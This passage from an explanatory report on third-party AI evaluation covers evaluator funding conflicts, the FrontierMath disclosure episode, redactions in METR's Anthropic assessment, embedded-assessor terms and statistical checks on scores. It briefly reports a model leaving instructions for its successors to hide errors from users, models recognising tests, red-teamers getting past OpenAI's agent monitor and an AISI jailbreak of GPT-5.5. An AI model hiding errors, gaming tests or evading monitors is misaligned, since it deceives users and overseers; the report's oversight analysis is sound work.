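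Because Transluce gives percentages, a reader can see that employees of one company supplied nearly a third of its income. If those donors lost interest, Transluce would have to shrink or replace the money quickly. The donations also come from personal holdings. If these are largely shares in the donors' employer, as seems likely, a report that lowered the company's value would leave them with less to give, which puts pressure on Transluce even if no donor ever mentions a report.

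The policy counts someone as a "developer employee" only if an AI developer employed them when they made the gift. An engineer who left Anthropic before donating her shares does not count, nor does an early investor who never worked there. The 38 per cent is therefore a minimum for the share Transluce received from people whose wealth depends on those two companies. Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors' stakes applies even to Transluce, which discloses much more than most evaluators.

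For each evaluation meant to reassure the public, Transluce also discloses whether it has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of either. A Transluce report on a Google model should therefore mention the gifts from Anthropic's staff. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it directly or through a spouse or dependant, may not work on evaluations of that developer's systems. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce may then remove them from the work or have someone scrutinise it more closely. The policy has no rule on how long a past job counts as a conflict, so someone would have to judge the case of the former OpenAI consultant.

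Evaluators differ on which funding they accept. METR refuses the kind of employee donations that supplied 38 per cent of Transluce's revenue. Apollo Research charges developers for its work, which METR will not do. Transluce could argue that its arrangement is cleaner because a gift from an employee has no contract attached and the company does not control it. Apollo could argue the same of its fees because they are public, limited and tied to a defined job. AEF-1 allows both kinds of funding, so readers can infer little about where an evaluator's money comes from if they know only that it complies with AEF-1.

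### FrontierMath

The best-known failure of disclosure in AI evaluation predates AEF-1. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept most of the problems private to prevent contamination. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent, but on 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent.

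That same day Epoch added a line to the benchmark's paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025, after an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the line, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that the agreement had stopped Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

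For about ten weeks, most readers believed that no AI company had seen the FrontierMath test. By the time they learned otherwise, the 25 per cent figure had spread worldwide. Readers could still revise their opinion of the score, but the mathematicians who had contributed problems could not take them back, so they lost more.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and it scored about 10 per cent when Epoch ran it on FrontierMath. The gap between this and OpenAI's 25 per cent has possible explanations other than training on the answers. OpenAI got 25 per cent with a setting that used much more computing, and its December chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better harness or a different subset of the problems. The public version of o3 was tuned for speed and everyday use, and differed from the one OpenAI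 had tested in December. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but the secrecy made the innocent explanations harder to believe, which damaged both OpenAI and Epoch.

Epoch then stated publicly that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 so that it could check OpenAI's results. It promised to tell contributors about funding and access at the outset, and began printing a statement of OpenAI's role beside the scores. When it added a harder tier of 50 problems in 2025, it held back 20 of them.

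A disclosure is much more useful when some problems were withheld from the developer, because a reader can compare the model's score on those problems with its score on the ones the developer has seen. SecureBio does this routinely with its own private tasks. If few problems are withheld, only a large gap between the two scores would be convincing. For example, if a model solves 12 of 50 withheld problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 37 per cent.

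### Whether disclosure works

Evidence from medicine, which has the longest experience of declared conflicts, shows that sponsorship predicts findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with other studies. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the sponsor's product and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. At the first ratio, if independent studies favoured a drug half the time, sponsored studies would favour it about 64 per cent of the time.

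A reader could not have corrected for this by inspecting the studies' methods. The sponsored studies were no worse on most of the usual checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at hiding from patients and doctors who received which treatment. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed. But a company can also run a well-run trial against a weak rival or too low a dose of a good one, just as a developer can choose benchmarks where its model does well and run them correctly. The review also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results, so readers of an evaluation report have good reason to check its summary against its tables.

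Knowing that a source is sponsored is therefore useful, but disclosing the sponsorship may not improve anyone's behaviour, and one well-known experiment suggested that it can make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. Estimators whose advisers were paid for high estimates were told this in one version of the experiment but not in another.

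Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to push the estimate up suggested about $20, and those whose incentive the estimators knew about suggested about $24. The estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were higher than those of estimators who were not told about the incentive. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect a discount, or because they feel that a warning has released them from the duty to be fair.

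The result has held up only in part. The same three researchers found the pattern again with house prices, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). But in an experiment reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found that disclosure made advisers neither more nor less truthful. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict, which the coin experiment had not. More advisers turned down the incentive when they knew they would have to disclose the conflict, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had none.

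That last finding may be the most useful for AI evaluators, because they can avoid some of their conflicts. A tester can sell her shares or put off job talks until the report is out, and she is more likely to do so if she would otherwise have to disclose the conflict in print. If the checklist has no question about job talks, she doesn't have that reason to put them off. METR will need access to unreleased models whatever it declares, so disclosing that need can only warn the reader.

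Readers may not use disclosures well. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, even when the trial was rigorous. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues found that reviewers at a medical journal rated papers almost the same whether or not they received the authors' declarations. Perhaps the reviewers were confident that they could judge the work directly because they had the whole paper, while the doctors had only a summary.

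A reader of an evaluation report has a harder task than either group. To discount a favourable report correctly, she needs to know how many unfavourable results the evaluator would change under pressure, but she can learn only the size of the pressure from a declaration. Transluce's 32 per cent is consistent with it changing no results. A declaration is more useful if it includes details she can check, such as which evaluator had the job talks and which judgements that person made. If METR named the parts of its Anthropic assessment that the candidate had worked on, a critic could check whether their wording was gentler than the data justified.

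## Access, redaction and the right to publish

Critics can check little of the wording of METR's Anthropic assessment against the data, because Anthropic removed much of the data before publication. What readers learn from an outside evaluation depends on what the developer shows the evaluator and what it lets the evaluator publish.

### What an evaluator needs to see

The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and proposes three levels. At AL1, the lowest, the evaluator can send prompts and read answers but receives little other information. AL2 adds partial access to the model's workings and substantial information.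 At AL3 the evaluator can examine the model's internals and receives comprehensive information.

The level of access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. With a customer's access, an evaluator can measure how often a product refuses dangerous requests. To show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, the evaluator needs a version without the safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it.

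Evaluators need the model's reasoning to support some claims. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. Unlike a score, the full text can reveal that a model recognised a test or planned a shortcut. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies supplied the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. Reasoning that mentions cheating is strong evidence of cheating, but innocent reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

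To explain why a model behaves as it does, an evaluator needs to know about its training. OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who received only the finished model could easily have missed this.

An evaluator has to test a company's internal systems to find out whether the company would catch a misbehaving model. In 2026 an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR announced in October that the two had found several new weaknesses. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, and nobody could have discovered this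 by questioning ChatGPT.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because they cannot ask for a record if they don't know it exists.

Developers take a risk when they grant this access. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, it limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

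### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious report to come from this kind of access so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,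 quotes METR's description of what it received, including its acknowledgement that Anthropic refused a small number of items as too sensitive. METR believes the two Anthropic researchers who helped it most were the company's best informed on the subject.

METR's most precise result comes from an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores, modelled on an Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

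The interval does not include uncertainty from METR's choices of method. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is below the interval. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

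METR's overall conclusion is broader than the benchmark result. It judges that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the true figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR calls this conclusion subjective and says that most of the project's staff hold it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that percentage, if the overall rate has doubled, AI supplies an extra 0.8 of the old rate, and Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old rate without it. If the overall rate is only 1.3 times the old one, AI supplies an extra 0.24. Uncertainty about the overall rate therefore makes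 any estimate of AI's contribution uncertain too.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls they reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. Suppose that half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The project then takes

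1/2 + (1/2)/12 = 0.54

of its original time, so it is only about 1.85 times as fast. The result is close to METR's estimate only because the example assumes a half, but it shows that both figures could be true.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing, and saw no evidence of significant ones. However, it says it is not confident in this finding, and its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. An equally sincere evaluator who had left after three weeks might have reported something different.

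The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

### The case for the redactions

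Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk that worries METR. He thinks Anthropic got this trade-off right, and says the company is still assessing it.

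The argument is strong where it concerns methods. If one training technique had produced most of the gain, a sentence naming it could save a competitor months of experiments, and that competitor might have weaker safeguards. METR's reviewers and the public would then have more transparency but also a faster AI race.

The commercial reason for redaction is less convincing for overall figures. KSL reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and it is harder to see how a rival could benefit from knowing that Anthropic is moving 1.8 or 2.3 times as fast as before. The commercial and safety reasons also support many of the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

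Anthropic's August risk report gives some grounds for suspicion. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But it omitted the company's doubt, which no competitor could have used as a roadmap.

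### What a reader can still check

The redactions affect METR's findings unequally.

| METR's finding | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before | The scores of released models, but not those of unreleased ones |
| Faster growth in training computing is not the cause | Very little, because Anthropic holds the records |
| AI accounts for most of the acceleration | Little beyond the staff polls, which METR considers weak |
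| No significant bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | None of the redacted analysis, though events will test the prediction |

The benchmark finding is the easiest to check. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Those models matter more than the small difference suggests. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but the unreleased models are evidence against that. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can test whether the scores hold up.

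But readers have to decide now how much weight to give an opinion whose basis they cannot see. Someone could reasonably give it none, since readers cannot demand METR's data as an opposing lawyer could under Rule 705. If the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, METR chose one, and a different team might have chosen another.

But readers who ignore METR's judgement and draw their own conclusions from the published evidence are relying on what Anthropic allowed them to see. METR formed its judgement from nearly all the evidence, including what Anthropic later removed, and its main conclusions were published unchanged. That judgement is harder to check than the published numbers, but Anthropic had less opportunity to shape it.

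It is also unclear which way any pressure on METR would push. A finding that research has doubled in speed embarrasses Anthropic, which had estimated a smaller increase and whose chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. The same finding could please investors shortly before a stock market listing. A reader who suspected that METR wanted to please Anthropic would not know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

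METR's opinion deserves some weight, but more on some points than on others. Public evidence independently supports the claim that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide to the size of the acceleration than the narrower statistical interval, because it allows for doubts that the interval leaves out. The claims about AI's share and about bottlenecks depend much more on hidden evidence, and METR itself doubts them, so readers have little reason to be more confident in them than METR is.

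### Terms for evaluators inside the company

McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from Anthropic's newer programme of embedded assessors, which has different rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the programme by saying that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it will show that material to evaluators and let them report their conclusions.

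The terms emerged from a dispute. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, according to a source quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

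Under the new arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

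So far METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after the review. Until SecureBio moves up, Anthropic can block its reviews, so people reading a published one won't necessarily know whether others were blocked.

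OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will carry out two assessments, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish.

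Apollo Research has given the fullest account of its terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
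|---|---|---|
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Items OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None over conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
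| Staff | Encouraged to talk to METR as colleagues | Authorised staff chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo may suggest people |

Both companies have given up the power to suppress a conclusion but kept some power over the evidence for it. OpenAI has agreed not to redact or withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, since almost any embarrassing record inside an AI company is also confidential. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for dispute resolution, which may help the assessors more than the promise.

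OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay can be sensible if the report describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit before OpenAI repairs it. But at the current pace of releases, even with a short delay, a report on a model could appear when customers are already moving to its successor.

OpenAI's most unusual term concerns conversations with staff. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

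This rule has a fair justification, since an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong about another team's work, and a report that repeated the mistake would harm OpenAI unfairly. But employees' information is most valuable to an evaluator when the company would rather not confirm it. If an employee mentions an incident that left no accessible record, Apollo can use that to guide its research but may be unable to publish it. Employees also depend on OpenAI for their jobs, and OpenAI chooses which of them Apollo meets. Unlike Britain's air accident investigators, Apollo cannot compel answers.

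In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access, matching Anthropic's pledge. thezvi argues that the November terms fall well short of this, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible organisations and valuable projects when, in his view, nobody was forcing it to act. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Apollo describes it as a step towards broader rights. Scoped access may suit a small team, which can examine four well-defined questions in four months more thoroughly than it could examine a whole company, but the company has agreed in advance to every question the team will ask.

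Anthropic's terms are also unclear. CNA lists customer data, privileged material and model architecture as things METR cannot see, while UA.News lists them as examples of things Anthropic may redact. If Anthropic may redact only those, it could no longer remove most of the kinds of evidence it took out of the November assessment, such as data on efficiency or bottlenecks, but it could redact the next assessment much like the last if the permitted categories also include anything that might speed up a competitor. METR's first report as an embedded assessor should show which reading is right.

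### Partial remedies

An evaluator that has to accept redactions can still tell readers whether the hidden material affects its conclusions. METR had negotiated the right to do this, and its November assessment opens with such a statement. Apollo insisted on a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and considers that right essential to the agreement.

If an evaluator says only that its redactions matter, readers will guess at what was redacted and may be misled. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. An evaluator could prevent such guesswork by giving one conclusion from the public evidence alone and another from all the evidence. In the November assessment, the published benchmark result was 1.9 and METR's overall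 judgement was about 2, so the hidden evidence may not have moved the central estimate much. METR could have said whether it did without disclosing any of the evidence.

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Similarly, in American civil litigation, a party that withholds a document as legally privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim, and a judge can then read the document in private. METR's table shows readers where the gaps are, but they have no judge to hear their objections. The table is also limited because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

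A second reviewer with full access could do part of the judge's work. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received the unredacted text beforehand and discussed the public version's omissions in its review. But a reviewer can fill this role only if judging the omissions is part of the task. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not considered whether leaving it out was appropriate.

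For the November assessment, a second reviewer would need to read METR's 100 pages and the data behind them. The gain could be considerable. Suppose that a reader thinks METR has a 70 per cent chance of having interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and that another team, equally good, reaches the same verdict without knowing METR's. If the only choices are right and wrong, the chance that both are right rises to

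0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

The calculation assumes that the two teams' errors are unrelated, so Goldman's warning about experts who would have agreed anyway applies here too. Anthropic might also object that each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

A government body could be the second reader. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would make access compulsory. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has suggested that companies could share sensitive findings with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that a duty to disclose risks could give developers a reason to avoid discovering them.

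Another solution is to delay release of the full report, because technical secrets lose their value over time. An evaluator and a developer could agree to deposit the report with a third party, such as a national archive or a law firm, for release after, say, two years. The evaluator would publish the full report's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file, on the same day as the public version. Changing even one letter of the file would change the string, so anyone could later confirm that the released report was the one written at the time.

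Because a sealed deposit would eventually make the private evidence public, evaluators would have a strong reason to be careful, and developers would have a reason not to redact material that was merely embarrassing. But the deposit would not help anyone who has to act before it is opened. For example, an investor deciding in 2026 whether to buy Anthropic's shares would not learn until 2028 whether METR's reading of the hidden evidence was reasonable.

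## Testing the measurement

Even with redactions, most evaluation reports publish scores, and a challenger can learn a great deal about a score by asking the evaluator a few questions. An evaluator who worked carefully will have the answers on file, so a vague reply suggests that the work was not done carefully.

### Chance

Suppose a report gives a model 65 per cent because it passed 78 of 120 tasks. Another 120 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures that variation, and for a pass rate p on n tasks it is

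√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 120) ≈ 0.044

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 56 to 73 per cent.

This calculation treats each task as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong. Suppose the evaluator wrote the tasks by planting six faults in each of 20 programs. A model that misunderstands a program will tend to fail all six of its tasks. If results within a program have a correlation of 0.4, the variance grows by a factor of

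1 + (6 − 1) × 0.4 = 3

so the 120 tasks are worth only 40 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 50 to 80 per cent.

Repeated runs cause the same problem. The invented group ran each of its 114 sound tasks five times, and treating the 570 runs as independent would have narrowed the interval from 53–67 per cent to 56–64. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) worked out the statistics for language models. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for these calculations, Miller showed that the correct standard errors can be more than three times those evaluators usually report. The methods are decades old, so evaluators have little excuse for not using them.

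A challenger should ask how many unrelated groups the tasks fall into, and whether the interval accounts for that grouping. A total of 6,000 trials is a poor answer if they all come from 20 programs.

A result of zero failures needs a confidence interval too. If a model misbehaved in none of 200 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, by the same arithmetic used for Pieces' hospital summaries. At that rate, a product that handled 10,000 such requests a day would misbehave about 150 times a day. If the 200 trials were 20 prompts run ten times each, and the model always responded the same way to a given prompt, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

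Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. Suppose a second model passes 70 of the same 120 tasks, so that its interval overlaps heavily with the first model's. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the evidence of a difference lies in the tasks that only one of them passed. If there were 12 such tasks and the first model passed 10 of them, two equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 4 per cent of the time. If there were 40 and the first model passed 24, they would do so about a quarter of the time. The totals are 78 and 70 in both cases, so the challenger needs the task-by-task results to distinguish them.

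### The grader

When a model grades the answers, its mistakes affect the score. Suppose the grader passes 95 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, it passes 57 of those and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, and the reported score is 65 per cent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the calculation with a method that dates from 1978 and corrects estimates of how common a condition is when the screening test is imperfect. If p is the observed pass rate, q₁ the share of correct answers the grader passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers it fails, the true score is

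(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60

The correction is itself uncertain because the grader's error rates are estimated from a sample. If the rates above came from 100 correct and 100 wrong human-labelled answers, and the 65 per cent from 120 independent tasks, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of about 47 to 72 per cent for the true score.

This grader overrates any model whose true score is below 80 per cent and underrates any model whose true score is above it. It also makes the differences between models look smaller. If one model truly scores 90 per cent and another 50, the report would show 87.5 and 57.5.

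To audit a grader, an evaluator draws a random sample of the answers it graded, both passes and failures, and gives them to experts who cannot see its verdicts. Two experts should label some of the same answers, since the grader cannot be expected to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. The evaluator then works out how often the grader passed correct answers and how often it passed wrong ones. A single agreement rate is not enough. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time but catches no mistakes.

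The evaluator should also calculate the grader's error rates separately for each model. Suppose two models both truly score 60 per cent, and the grader passes 95 per cent of each model's correct answers. The first model writes more persuasively, so the grader passes 30 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent of the second model's. The first model then appears to score 69 per cent and the second 65. Correcting both scores with the second model's error rates widens the false lead from four points to more than five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any use of the same error rates for several models.

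The choice of grading model also matters. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra, 15 open scientific problems and had Astra grade the resulting papers. Astra came first. Human scientists agreed with all its verdicts on the direction of the research, but with only about two thirds of those on scientific quality. Astra may well have earned its lead, since it wrote 11 papers without an integrity violation and the runner-up on that count wrote six, but Astra also judged the violations. Grading the papers again with another company's model would show whether the ranking depends on the grader.

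### The system under test

A sound score may come from a different system than the one people use. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that placed it second on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. Meta mentioned this, but not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer. It also changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

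Since then, outside evaluators have often stated which checkpoint, or saved version of a still-changing model, they tested. Naming the checkpoint doesn't show how much the model changed afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint with the same name, which completed the attack in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

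Safeguards can change after a test as well. AISI's experts spent six hours developing a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented AISI from verifying the final setup. This is a good disclosure because readers can see that AISI's finding concerns the earlier safeguards and that AISI has not confirmed that the updated ones work.

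The same model can perform differently through different suppliers, who may limit how much text it can take in or store its weights at lower precision. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found that 98 per cent of the results in its public database left out the platform that served the model or marked it as unknown. The International Network advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and investigate if the results differ substantially from the developer's. This can catch a faulty copy of the model, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when the score is too low will bias the results towards the developer's figure.

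A challenger should ask for the exact version, the date, the supplier, the reasoning setting, the safeguards, and the developer's account of what changed before release. A product name is not enough, and neither is "a near-final version" without an explanation of what was still unfinished.

### Harness and budget

A test can miss an ability if the token budget is too small. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 per cent when AISI gave seven models ten times as many tokens to attack two simulated networks. These gains took no special skill, so an attacker could get them by spending more money.

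AISI has since tried larger token budgets on several kinds of task. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's short hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task, from roughly 2 hours to 14, that they could complete 80 per cent of the time. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, and these failures look like a lack of ability.

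A bigger token budget doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A challenger should therefore ask for scores at several budgets. If the last increase added almost nothing, the score is probably near the limit for that harness. If scores were still rising at the largest budget, they don't show that the model cannot do the task.

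The harness can affect scores even more than the budget. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each action, and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's own settings, which keep it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a provider's harness.

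The higher figures are better evidence of what the models can do, and the lower ones are better for comparing them with models that ran under the same conditions. OpenAI, however, compared the 38.3 per cent that Sol had scored with its maker's best setup to the 30.2 per cent that Claude Opus 5 had scored on the official harness. In advice published two months earlier, OpenAI had told evaluators to use a shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses, for a controlled comparison, and to label any comparison between separately optimised systems as such.

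Too much tuning also distorts a score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, all of which would truly score 65 per cent, and reports the best result on 120 tasks. If the results varied independently, the best would average about 73 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice because every prompt is tested on the same tasks, but the chosen prompt would still be no better than the others. The International Network recommends tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final score. With 120 tasks, that leaves about 30 for the final score and gives an interval of 17 points either way. Evaluators with small benchmarks therefore have a reason to tune and score on the same tasks, so a challenger should ask whether the tasks used for the published score were also used to choose the prompt.

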